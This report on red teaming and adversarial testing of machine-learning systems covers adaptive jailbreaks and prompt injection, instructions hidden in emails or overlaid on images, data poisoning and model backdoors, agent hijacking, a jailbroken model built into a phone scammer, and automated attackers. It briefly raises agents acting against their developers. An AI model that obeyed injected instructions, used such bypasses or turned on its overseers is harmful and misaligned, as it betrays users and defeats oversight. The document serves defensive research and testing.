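A real attacker can make requests unlike those in the tester's collection. If the assistant refuses to write a phishing email in English, the attacker can try Welsh, or ask for one harmless-looking paragraph at a time. Each refusal can help the attacker improve the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise with each try. The 0.3 percent bound applies only to requests like those in the test and doesn't limit how often a different method might succeed. An attacker who finds a method that works can use it thousands of times or share it.

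Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90 percent for most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller but still serious effect, with adaptive attacks succeeding up to 50 percent of the time against defences that had done well against fixed ones. That experiment used 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for typical cases.

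A failed adaptive attack can be hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection and tests it with software that improves its injections by learning from the results. The software got no useful signal from those results, so it had no basis for improving. The paper limits its claims to fixed attacks and states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

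Testers can also easily overcount adaptive attempts. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. To interpret a failed campaign, testers need to know how often the same kind of campaign succeeds against a known unsafe model and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. If those rates were 90 and 10 percent, one failed campaign would multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If both were 90 percent, it would not change the odds.

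### Testing the abuse filter

The social network's image filter, which the invented gang of scammers attacked with disguised adverts, is well suited to adversarial testing. Its engineers could collect several thousand known scams in many languages and disguises, add harmless pictures that resemble them, and test the filter on the whole set whenever they change the model. If the new version lets through disguises that the old one blocked, which engineers call a regression, they can stop the release.

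The set would also reveal gaps in coverage that a simulated gang could easily miss, such as scams in less common languages and the cancer charity's deleted photographs.

Comparing two versions takes a lot of data when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that engineers would need about 3,700 independent inputs for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. They can often use fewer if they run the same inputs through both versions, which reduces the effect of differences between inputs.

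Testing the filter on any number of images would not have shown that an analyst had closed the case without telling the filter's engineers. The tests also couldn't show whether the gang would do better with private messages, how much its accounts cost, or whether it would still make a profit. A filter that improves from 96 to 98 percent on the test set is probably better, but the engineers can't tell from the score whether any criminal will give up.

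### Adversarial testing and benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models on the same task. An adversarial test can use a benchmark, new inputs written for one product and its rules, or both. The webmail company might start with a public collection of fraud requests, then add bank names, languages and delivery notices that its customers would recognise.

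Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming differs from benchmarking because it can find harms that no benchmark covers yet. Someone has to think of a harm before they can write a benchmark for it, and new model abilities can create harms that nobody has defined. For example, Microsoft's team wondered whether a persuasive language model could run phone scams. The team used a jailbreak to get a model to accept the task, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. They ended up with a working prototype of an automated scammer that could hold a conversation. A benchmark of written fraud requests could have shown that the model would agree to help, but it probably wouldn't have led anyone to build the rest of the system.

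The argument is persuasive, though Microsoft uses "red teaming" broadly enough to include much of what this report calls adversarial testing. To look for gender bias in another of its examples, testers asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying their sex, generated 50 images per prompt, and labelled the people in them by hand. The testers acted as ordinary users and had no attack to follow from start to finish. People who test single rules can therefore discover new harms, as long as they are free to write new tests.

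Once red teamers have found a harm, they can turn their prompts into a benchmark that others can use to check for it easily. A 2023 paper on attacking language models introduced AdvBench, whose 520 requests became the most reused set in the research that Wan and colleagues reviewed.

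## What changes when the target contains a learned model

A red team that has tried to move one cent out of a bank could also test a social network's image filter, because it already knows how to study a target, get in, avoid notice and write up the result. But learned models fail in ways that most bank software does not, and this affects how a team plans, tests and reports. Most of these differences have some precedent in ordinary software, which is partly why researchers disagree about whether ML red teaming is a branch of the older practice or something new.

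### Failures that occur only some of the time

An attack on a language model may fail once and then succeed with exactly the same words, whereas a stolen password works every time until someone changes it. The US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, measured this by trying to hijack AI agents. Repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 percent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

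One failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack works one time in five, a team that tries it once has an 80 percent chance of wrongly ruling it out. Fourteen attempts reduce that chance to about 4 percent, but they may also alert the blue team, so the red team should try only as often as the attacker it is simulating could risk. It should then report that "3 of 14 attempts succeeded" rather than that the system is "vulnerable".

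The two sides may also be unable to replay the attack afterwards. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users of an online model usually can't see which version they are using, and can't reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. The red team's log therefore needs more detail than usual. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and the tester's location. Most reporting forms had no specific question about these details beyond the model's name.

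Some failures aren't worth reporting. People expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so Cattell and colleagues see little use in a report of one missed email. A red team should look for a simple method of getting any email past the filter, because that is much more valuable to report.

Ordinary software can also fail unpredictably. In 2024 the security company Qualys found a flaw in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The attack depended on split-second timing and took about 10,000 tries on average in a test on an old version, described in an advisory on Openwall (2024). A tester who stopped after 1,000 would have missed it about nine times in ten. The Stack's *OpenSSH vulnerability CVE-2024-6387* reported that the attack took between six hours and a week and gave the attacker full control of the server. But a timing flaw like this comes from particular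 lines of code, which engineers can read and correct. Ubuntu and Debian, two widely used operating systems, were already distributing corrections the morning the flaw was disclosed.

### Causes that are hard to see

Sinha and colleagues note that common flaws in ordinary software usually come from a specific mistake, such as a badly set permission. When an image filter lets a disguised advert through, engineers cannot trace the failure to a faulty line of code, because the filter's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

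Microsoft's red team encountered this problem when it tested a model that accepts both text and images. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the model usually refused text requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers overlaid the instructions on an image. They recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training, which suggests a remedy more than it explains the cause.

Because there is no cause to look for, a red team has to find out which inputs trigger the failure by changing the language, format or wording and checking the model's output. The team also has to know what the model can do. A large model may follow harmful instructions written in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, while a small one may not understand them at all, in which case testing it for that attack would waste time. A model that gets better at following instructions may also get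 better at following an attacker's, so a team can't assume that last year's results apply to this year's model.

Classic red teams also attack programs whose code they can't read, such as commercial software or another company's online service, but someone at the vendor can read that code. With a learned model, even the developers can inspect every number in it and still not know why it failed.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

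When the bank learns that a maintenance script contains a password, an engineer can remove the password that afternoon. As fixes for a model, Cattell and colleagues list retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose, all of which take longer and may not work. Testers at NIST found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version, but new attacks they developed for the upgraded model succeeded far more often than the known ones.

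Sinha and colleagues give two examples of unpatchable flaws outside AI. The first is Spectre, a family of attacks on modern processors. These processors save time by starting work they may not need, and the discarded work can leave traces that reveal secrets such as passwords. The second is the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. Networks largely accept these announcements without checking them, so one network can announce another's addresses and receive its traffic. Too many networks depend on the protocol for it to be replaced. In such cases, engineers block known exploits, make attacks harder and add other layers of defence.

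Flaws like these are exceptions in ordinary software, whereas prompt injection and adversarial examples affect whole families of models. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise red teams to report the general weakness separately from each attack that uses it. In the webmail service, prompt injection is the general weakness, and the paragraph in white text is one attack that uses it. Stripping out invisible text would stop that attack, but the phisher could put the same instructions in the small print. The red team would do better to recommend a design that still works when the model is wrong, such as requiring a message to pass the sender checks whatever the model concludes.

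Fabian and Crisp also reported that some of their red team's findings had no simple fix, although ordinary measures such as restricting access to models and data greatly reduced the risk from many attacks.

Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix may mainly help attackers. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't recall the copies. Sinha and colleagues suggest that red teams may need to wait longer before publishing and coordinate with more of the people affected.

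### Harm without a break-in

Classic red teaming deals mainly with harm to organisations, such as the theft that the bank's red team set out to show was possible. A chatbot can hurt a person without any theft or intrusion, for example by encouraging a distressed user to stop eating. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about a model's potential to help with weapons. They also want teams to limit members' exposure to disturbing material and offer support afterwards, because testers face some of the same risks as content moderators.

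Success is also harder to judge, because people can disagree about whether a reply was harmful but not about whether the cent left the bank. Cattell and colleagues use Facebook's moderation system as an example. An outsider could collect its ordinary mistakes into a report that looks damning, and the company could dismiss a real flaw by saying the system was within its normal error rate. A red team should agree with the product's owner beforehand on what would count as harm.

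Software companies faced such questions before generative AI. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces today's public testing of AI partly to military and computer security and partly to how technology companies involved users in finding bugs and moderating content.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI companies' rules for reporting flaws, examined 320 AI incidents from a public database. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, while the companies and academic researchers tended to concentrate on technical flaws. This doesn't prove that harmful content is the more common problem, because the journalists, users and researchers who submit incidents are more likely to see an offensive reply than a stolen model.

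An AI agent might also act against its developer's intentions even when nobody has attacked it. Sinha and colleagues compare this to insider threats, which classic red teams already simulate. As with a dishonest employee, a team could start with the agent's accounts and tools and ask what the agent could do with them.

### Training data and model files as ways in

An attack on a model can begin months before the model exists, on a website its developer doesn't control. Fabian and Crisp imagine an attacker who buys expired web addresses that once hosted articles about a politician, fills the pages with praise for that politician, and waits for a developer to collect them as training data. Attackers can also use model files. Many of these files can run code, so Fabian and Crisp want companies to protect them as carefully as software.

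The red team has to look at where the data and files came from, who could have changed them, and whether anyone would have noticed. Poisoned data has no effect until the next round of training, and the effect may then be hard to undo, so a sensible team would tamper with a copy of the data and train a separate model on it. Some of these attacks also require access to a company's internal systems. Fabian and Crisp recommend combining expertise in poisoning with expertise in breaking into systems, since a specialist in one may not know how to do the other.

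The trap door that Schell's team hid in Multics is an older example of the same problem. The manufacturer couldn't find it even after learning that it existed, and a backdoored model contains no instructions that an inspector could search. Schell's team had to break into the manufacturer's computer to plant the trap door, whereas someone who poisons public web pages may not have to break into anything.

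### The argument that ML red teaming is a branch

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues argued that ML red teaming, which they call AI red teaming, is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. Several of them work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which has long coordinated responses to software flaws. They therefore know the older field well and have some stake in its methods. Their argument has three main premises.

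**Attackers take the weakest route.** An attacker will exploit a weakness in either the model or the database, so a team that tests only one of them isn't imitating an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that real attackers prefer simple methods supports this premise, as does Mandiant's attack on a banking chatbot through an ordinary database flaw. The argument doesn't cover failures that happen without an attacker.

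**Products mix models with ordinary software.** Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a product can be safe even if its model is not. For example, a mail assistant that obeys hidden instructions can't forward messages if the surrounding software doesn't let it send any. This applies less to a model that a developer releases on its own, because other people will decide later what to connect it to.

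Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, structured threat models, procedures for reporting flaws and well-maintained tools. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues describe most open-source tools for attacking AI as research code that few people maintain. They argue that cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, so extending it to AI should take less work than starting afresh. This argument is convincing for rules of engagement, which need few changes, but less so for psychological harm, where Sinha and colleagues themselves refer classic teams to outside experts.

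Together, the premises are a good reason to put both kinds of specialist on one team when the goal is to simulate an attacker, but they don't show that all AI testing belongs to computer security.

### What the published papers show

Sinha and colleagues cite the review that several of them helped write, which covers 99 AI papers and 69 classic ones, to show that the two fields work separately. The table compares the stages reported in each group of papers.

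| Stage or activity | 99 AI papers | 69 classic papers |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing goals and rules with the organisation** | None | Some |
| **Scanning its systems** | None | Some |
| **Analysing vulnerabilities** | None | Some |
| **Attacking conventional software** | None | Some |
| **Attacking an AI component** | All | None |

Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a security company's summary of the review, adds that 93 of the AI papers tested only direct prompt attacks and that just eight reported telling the developer about a flaw. These figures need some caution because the same summary puts the share devoted to jailbreaking at 85 percent, although 93 out of 99 is 94 percent.

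Some of the pattern arises because the reviewers counted papers. Papers about AI red teaming naturally attack AI. An academic testing a public chatbot has no client to agree rules with, and a new attack tends to be easier to publish than a complete account of an ordinary one. If the 69 classic papers were a random sample, finding no attack on AI would suggest that fewer than about 4 percent of such papers contain one, though that limit applies only to papers, not to red teaming in practice.

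Companies' own publications suggest more overlap between the fields. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red teams in 2018 and at first looked mainly for traditional security flaws and ways to evade older models. Google's AI red team also works closely with its classic one. These two large companies may not be typical, but given their examples, we can't tell from the review how separate the fields are in practice.

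### The case for separate rules

Cattell and colleagues think machine learning needs its own system for reporting flaws. In computer security, someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The flaw may then receive a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that MITRE manages. Under the catalogue's definition, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability.

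A model can do harm without meeting that definition. Cattell and colleagues imagine that an independent auditor certifies a model as unbiased, and someone later discovers bias against a group the auditor never examined. Members of the group, the model's users, the auditor and the vendor would all need to know about the bias, even though nobody has exploited anything.

Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a broader category, the "flaw", which covers any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Developers would publish the purpose and limits, and would have to extend them if many people started using the model in an unforeseen way. Software would help check each report, and an independent panel would settle disputes. *Building Trust* (2024) similarly proposes a central, neutral body that would give each confirmed safety hazard its own number.

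The existing CVE catalogue had also covered models inconsistently. By early 2024, Cattell and colleagues could find only two entries for machine learning systems. One was for an email security product whose model outsiders could copy. When researchers found a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, a coordination centre published a note, but the flaw received no CVE number.

Companies' own rules show a similar divide. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies that addressed specific AI problems usually accepted reports of model theft (90 percent) and prompt injection (71 percent), the problems that look most like traditional security breaches. They seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27 percent) or hallucinations (17 percent), which are false statements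 that a model invents.

In reply, Sinha and colleagues argue that vulnerabilities in AI and ordinary software don't differ in kind, even if the systems do. They say attackers will combine both, so separate groups could each miss part of the same attack. Piao and colleagues describe a related view, in which a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. This view works well for leaked data but doesn't help with the biased model, which has no attacker and no route to defend, so the two sides are partly arguing about different failures.

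In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) agree that testers pay too much attention to single models, but they also want to recover what they consider red teaming's original purpose, critical thinking. Whether that was the original purpose is debatable, because armies had long been playing the enemy. They propose examining the whole development of an AI system, including how models, users and surroundings affect each other.

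Poor coordination has already let a known vulnerability recur. Sinha and colleagues recount that researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, combines ideas from both sides. Reporters use one form for any kind of flaw. They state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it maliciously, so the system can handle both the biased model and the stolen data. They can then send the report to several developers, databases and security bodies at once. One recipient is the SEI's coordination centre, which can issue CVE numbers for AI flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

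The people involved also come from both sides. Avijit Ghosh helped write the proposal for a separate system and was a lead author of FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Lauren McIlvenny of the SEI, who advised the project, wants AI researchers to learn from computer security and adapt its practices where necessary. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

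### Google's division of labour

In their DEF CON talk, Brunner and colleagues avoided choosing one method for everything. They matched the work to three kinds of target.

| Target | Classic red teaming | ML red teaming | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ML APIs** | May be enough | Not listed | Not listed |
| **Model development** | Attack the infrastructure and supply chain | Take part in research to anticipate threats | Test the models |
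| **Product integrations** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An application programming interface (API) lets customers' software send requests to a model that another company runs. Much of what needs protecting is ordinary, such as accounts, access keys, billing, servers and the separation between customers' data. A classic red team knows how to attack all of these and may be enough, but it could overlook that a rival can copy the model by asking it many legitimate questions. If the API also lets the model run code or open files, it is closer to a finished product and needs more than a classic red team.

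During model development, there may be no product or customers, so a red team can't yet simulate a criminal's attack all the way to a realistic goal. The most valuable targets are the model and its training data. An attacker would probably reach them through the company's network or its suppliers, and testing those routes is a classic red team's job. Adversarial testing is also useful at this stage because developers can still retrain the model before anyone depends on it. The ML red team can work out which attacks from recent research are likely to matter once the model is in a product.

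The webmail service is a product integration and needs all three. A classic red team would attack the mail servers and staff accounts. Engineers would run adversarial tests on the writing assistant's fraud rule and on the phishing filter whenever the model changed. The ML red team would act as the fraud gang and test whether hidden instructions, a trusted sender's stolen account and a slow response to complaints could together let a fraudulent message reach thousands of customers.

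## The skills and inputs an ML red team needs

Brunner and colleagues said at DEF CON that an ML red team needs an attacker mindset, expertise in machine learning, and machine learning deployed in production. To play the fraud gang against the webmail service, for example, a team needs people who think like fraudsters, people who understand the phishing filter, and a working service to attack. Brunner and colleagues also listed threat intelligence, since without it the team has to make up the gang it imitates. Some exercises need other specialists, such as a chemist who can tell whether a recipe would work.

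### Attacker mindset

Fabian and Rosenblatt call a strong attacker mindset the "most critical asset" for attacking AI systems, and say most red teams already have it. This mindset consists largely of habits that people can learn.

One habit is to start from the attacker's goal. A phishing gang wants a customer to read a message and believe it, so it might send a calendar invitation that the phishing filter never checks. A tester who starts by asking how to make the filter output "legitimate" could miss this attack.

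A red team also needs to look for the easiest route. In Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk's *Google expert reveals*, a podcast interview, Fabian says that even hackers who work for governments effectively have nine-to-five jobs, with bosses, targets and performance reviews. They may have large budgets, but they still have reasons to prefer an easy method.

Fabian's example is an attack by Google's classic red team. The team bought USB plasma globes and added a chip to each that made the computer treat the globe as a keyboard. It found employees on LinkedIn who were celebrating five years at the company and sent them the globes as presents through corporate headquarters. When some employees plugged them in, the chips typed commands that installed software letting the team control the computers remotely.

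The attack also shows a third habit, combining weaknesses. Anyone could look up work anniversaries, headquarters forwarded parcels, and computers accepted new keyboards. A security review might have rated each of these as minor or left it out.

Attackers also have to persist through repeated failure. Fabian estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of the attacks his team tries succeed. At that rate, each step takes 10 to 20 attempts on average, and a three-step attack takes 30 to 60. If attempts are independent, a team that gave up on a step after five tries would miss a workable route 59 to 77 percent of the time.

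Fabian also recommends curiosity, by which he means asking how you would have built a system and what mistakes you would have made. For example, the webmail service's developers might have saved money by sending the model only the first part of each long email, so a curious tester would check what happens to the rest.

People acquire these habits mostly by attacking things and reading about real attacks, so an experienced classic red team is the obvious place to recruit. Testers who lack these habits tend to list bad outputs but can't explain who would want those outputs or what that person would do next.

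### How much machine learning attackers need

The best-known evidence that attackers do not need mathematics dates from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks that used gradients and found none. They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July alone, the company's detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

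Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 pages that might have been built to evade the detector, and published the screenshots. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. Criminals had known these tricks for decades, but the tricks still worked against a modern commercial product.

The sample is a poor guide to how rare mathematical attacks are. It came from pages the detector was uncertain about, so the experts would never have seen a page that an attacker had altered enough for the detector to confidently label it harmless. It is also hard to tell from a finished page how someone made it. Even if 100 randomly chosen pages contained no mathematical attacks, the true share could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. The researchers answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" when asked whether real attackers compute gradients.

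Simple tricks still take skill. The same researchers studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries (test pages) as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the attack that used fewer queries may have taken more working time. Research papers rarely report that time. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending ML that appeared at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included human labour.

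Microsoft's experience with newer products supports the same conclusion. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate much more widely on internet forums than computed ones. But the people who tried these basic techniques were specialists who knew which ones were worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say attackers prefer simple methods because most models take little effort to jailbreak, so attackers may need better methods as jailbreaking gets harder.

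Some attacks already require considerable expertise. Nasr and colleagues, who got a malicious PDF past Gmail's scanners, collected 20 million files to train their substitute models. They also had to understand each file format well enough to change a file without breaking it. They say skilled malware writers often lack the skills to fool a model, and they designed the attack so that different people could do the two jobs.

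Poisoning training data or planting a backdoor takes a similar combination of skills. Someone who breaks into a company's training system still has to know which examples to change, how many, and whether the effect will survive further training. Fabian gave Help Net Security a fictional example in which the classic red team compromises an employee and gets into internal systems, and the AI red team uses that access to put a backdoor in a model. He doubted that a company could easily find one person with both skills, and suggested pairing specialists.

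Different attacks on ML systems require different skills. Anyone who can write a persuasive paragraph can try to inject instructions into a mail assistant, but altering an image filter's training data takes other skills. Two of Fabian's remarks can therefore both be true, though they seem to conflict. In 2023 he told Help Net Security that attacking ML systems takes a "very deep and detailed understanding" of the technology. In March 2026, he and Rosenblatt wrote that many attacks, such as prompt injection, don't require a PhD.

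A team without ML expertise is most likely to make mistakes when an attack fails. It may run a published attack unchanged and, when that fails, report that the filter is robust, whereas a specialist would have adapted the attack and tried again. It may also recommend a fix that doesn't work. Nasr and colleagues tried several standard defences, including retraining the model from a different random starting point, but none reduced the attack's success enough, so they had to develop their own.

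Not everyone on the team needs this knowledge. Fabian, who started Google's AI red team, says in the podcast that he is not an AI expert himself, but he made sure the team included people who are.

### Machine learning in production

Third, an ML red team needs a product that people use. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and can reach sensitive information or take actions. Attackers seldom have much reason to attack a model on its own, unless they want to steal it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) similarly observes that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

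Facebook's spam detector shows how much the system around a model can matter. As Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, the detector has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other methods. The first layers block high-volume attacks, including attempts to learn about the detector by sending it thousands of test messages. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The response is also delayed, so a spammer may not know which message caused a suspension, or that a model was involved. A researcher with a copy of the last layer's model could fool it repeatedly and still learn little about whether spam would get past the whole detector.

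Testing only the model can also miss weaknesses in the software around it. In one of Microsoft's operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues attacked an AI product that processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A specially made video file could exploit a flaw in FFmpeg to reach the company's internal systems. No test of the model would have found this flaw. The product's owners updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the internal network.

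A red team can learn some facts about a product only by using it. Nasr and colleagues had a copy of Magika, Gmail's file-sorting model, but they had to send files through Gmail to learn that other rules could route a file before it reached Magika. An attack designed around the model alone would have failed for reasons its designers couldn't see.

To test a live product, a red team needs the owner's permission, agreed rules of engagement, and accounts it may attack. Fabian's team makes these accounts as realistic as it can. If the imaginary victim lives in a particular country, someone there creates the account from a local internet connection. The blue team uses such details to judge whether an attack is real, so a carelessly made account could reveal that the attack is an exercise.

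Smaller companies may have only a test copy of their product, which is safer to attack but often lacks the real product's traffic, spending limits and on-call staff. A company with no machine learning in its products has little for an ML red team to attack end to end, but it may still want specialists to examine its training data and anticipate threats.

### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence helps a team decide which attacker to imitate. Fabian and Rosenblatt list Google's sources: two groups that study hackers (Mandiant and the Google Threat Intelligence Group), a team that tests for abusive content, and research from Google DeepMind. Few companies have anything comparable, but most have their own records. The webmail service could study phishing emails that its filter missed and customers reported. Apruzzese and colleagues used a similar source, the pages that their security company's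 detector couldn't classify.

Without such evidence, a team can easily prepare for the wrong attacker. In 2022, phishers were stretching logos, but a team that took its ideas from research conferences would have prepared for carefully calculated changes to an image.

Intelligence about new kinds of attack is especially scarce. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, August 2026) discusses attackers who use AI agents. There is still little concrete evidence about what these attackers are building, so Fabian reasons from their incentives. Spies who have spent months getting into one network probably won't risk an unpredictable agent giving them away. Ransomware gangs attack many victims and can tolerate mistakes, so they have more reason to use agents. He also expects agents to pose as people online and slowly win a victim's trust before sending a malicious link.

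These are only predictions, but they can suggest useful tests. If the webmail service's filter scores each email separately, it might pass three weeks of friendly messages and then fail to flag the link sent in the fourth. The team could test this before any gang is known to have tried it, and revise the scenario when it has better evidence.

### Subject experts and speakers of other languages

Red teamers may need a subject expert to tell whether a model's answer about a virus would help someone make a weapon, though they can usually tell on their own when they have gained access to someone's mailbox. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team calls in experts for such answers. Without an expert, a team may raise the alarm over confident nonsense or pass an answer whose one dangerous detail only a specialist would notice.

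Expertise also matters when the user means no harm. A tester with a security background could convincingly play a person in distress but still misjudge the chatbot's reply. Microsoft's testers have played such users in long conversations with chatbots, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who said they intended to harm themselves. They are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. The guidelines describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and set out how badly each kind of reply might affect the user.

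Models learn mostly from English text, and developers do most of their safety testing in English. Microsoft's team tested Phi-3.5, a small language model, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Its developers had done the later stages of training, including safety training, only in English, but the model's refusals carried over to the other three languages surprisingly well. All three have plenty of text online, so the result may not hold for languages with much less. Attackers can also exploit languages that are rare in training data. Microsoft's testers started with prompts in one such language when they combined several weaknesses to reach users' private data.

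People in different places disagree about what is harmful, so translating English test prompts isn't enough. A remark about an election or a religious group may be harmless in one country and incite violence in another. A native speaker who knows local politics can write tests that a translator wouldn't think of.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that company employees who do red teaming may have little training in languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and that their employers don't reward them for acquiring it. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, which deals with abuse of online services. The researchers drew on their related work and published accounts and did no new survey of red teams, so their essay can't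 establish how common these gaps are. They work at Microsoft Research but used no internal information from Microsoft.

Public events can bring in a wider range of people. At DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful outputs from leading language models, and the organisers removed technical obstacles so that people with no programming experience could take part. Gillespie and colleagues see value in this variety, but warn that asking members of marginalised groups to demonstrate how a model might insult them can become exploitative.

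### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a more permanent attempt to find outside expertise. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no single internal team can supply all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing now requires.

The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft's AI red team funds 18 university laboratories on six continents. Some study how people could attack or misuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. In the second, Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can join its red team for particular operations and whose expertise might be in a type of attack, a language or a technical field.

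The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft can't require the laboratories to work on its products or deliver particular results. This protects their independence, but the money may not fill the gaps in Microsoft's own testing. For example, a group at New York University will use its gift to research longer-term concerns about highly capable AI (NYU, 2026). The gifts are also small. NYU received $25,000, and so did the University of Washington, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). If every laboratory received the same amount, the total would be $450,000.

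The network of specialists is closer to what a red team needs, because its members will take part in operations. Its value will depend partly on how much of a product Microsoft lets them examine and how early Microsoft brings them in. For example, a Hindi speaker who joins in the last week can check translations but probably can't change the scenario.

### Support for testers

Some of this work is unpleasant. To check whether a model will describe child abuse or encourage suicide, a tester has to prompt it to do so and often read the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say red teams need procedures that let testers step away, and resources to support their mental health.

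Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming to content moderation, in which people review disturbing posts for social media companies. Those companies overlooked the psychological harm for years, partly because the public knew little about who did the job. AI companies began by using their own engineers, as social media companies had, and some now pass the work to outside contractors, often overseas. Contractors are harder to protect because responsibility for them is spread across several firms. Employees have more secure jobs, but they may feel unable to refuse assignments, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns publicly.

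A manager can reduce the harm by telling people what they will see before they agree to take part, limiting the hours they spend on the worst material, and letting them move to other work without giving a reason. Software can sort the outputs first so that people read fewer of them. These measures have a practical purpose as well as a moral one. An exhausted tester will probably rate the hundredth violent story less carefully than the first, and an experienced tester who resigns is hard to replace.

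### What automation supplies

Microsoft built PyRIT, a free software toolkit, because its red team could no longer test every product by hand. The toolkit contains collections of prompts, programs that reword or encode them, automated attack strategies, and graders that score the results. A tester chooses a goal and combines the parts. The software can send the same prompt hundreds of times, which helps the team estimate how often a failure occurs.

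PyRIT gives a person tools for attacking a model. OpenAI has gone further and trained models to do the attacking. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated red teamer that looks for ways to hijack a browser agent. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and receives rewards for successful ones.

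OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced a stronger attacker, also called GPT-Red, which writes an attack, observes how the target responds, and revises it. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing a genuine failure, such as getting a defender to follow an injected instruction. The defenders earned rewards for resisting and for finishing their original task, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as success.

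OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of them and human red teamers in 13 percent. This doesn't show that GPT-Red is six times as good at red teaming, because people had already chosen the targets and goals, which is much of a red team's work. Software can also make far more attempts than a person, so a fair comparison would have to account for the number of attempts and the cost on each side.

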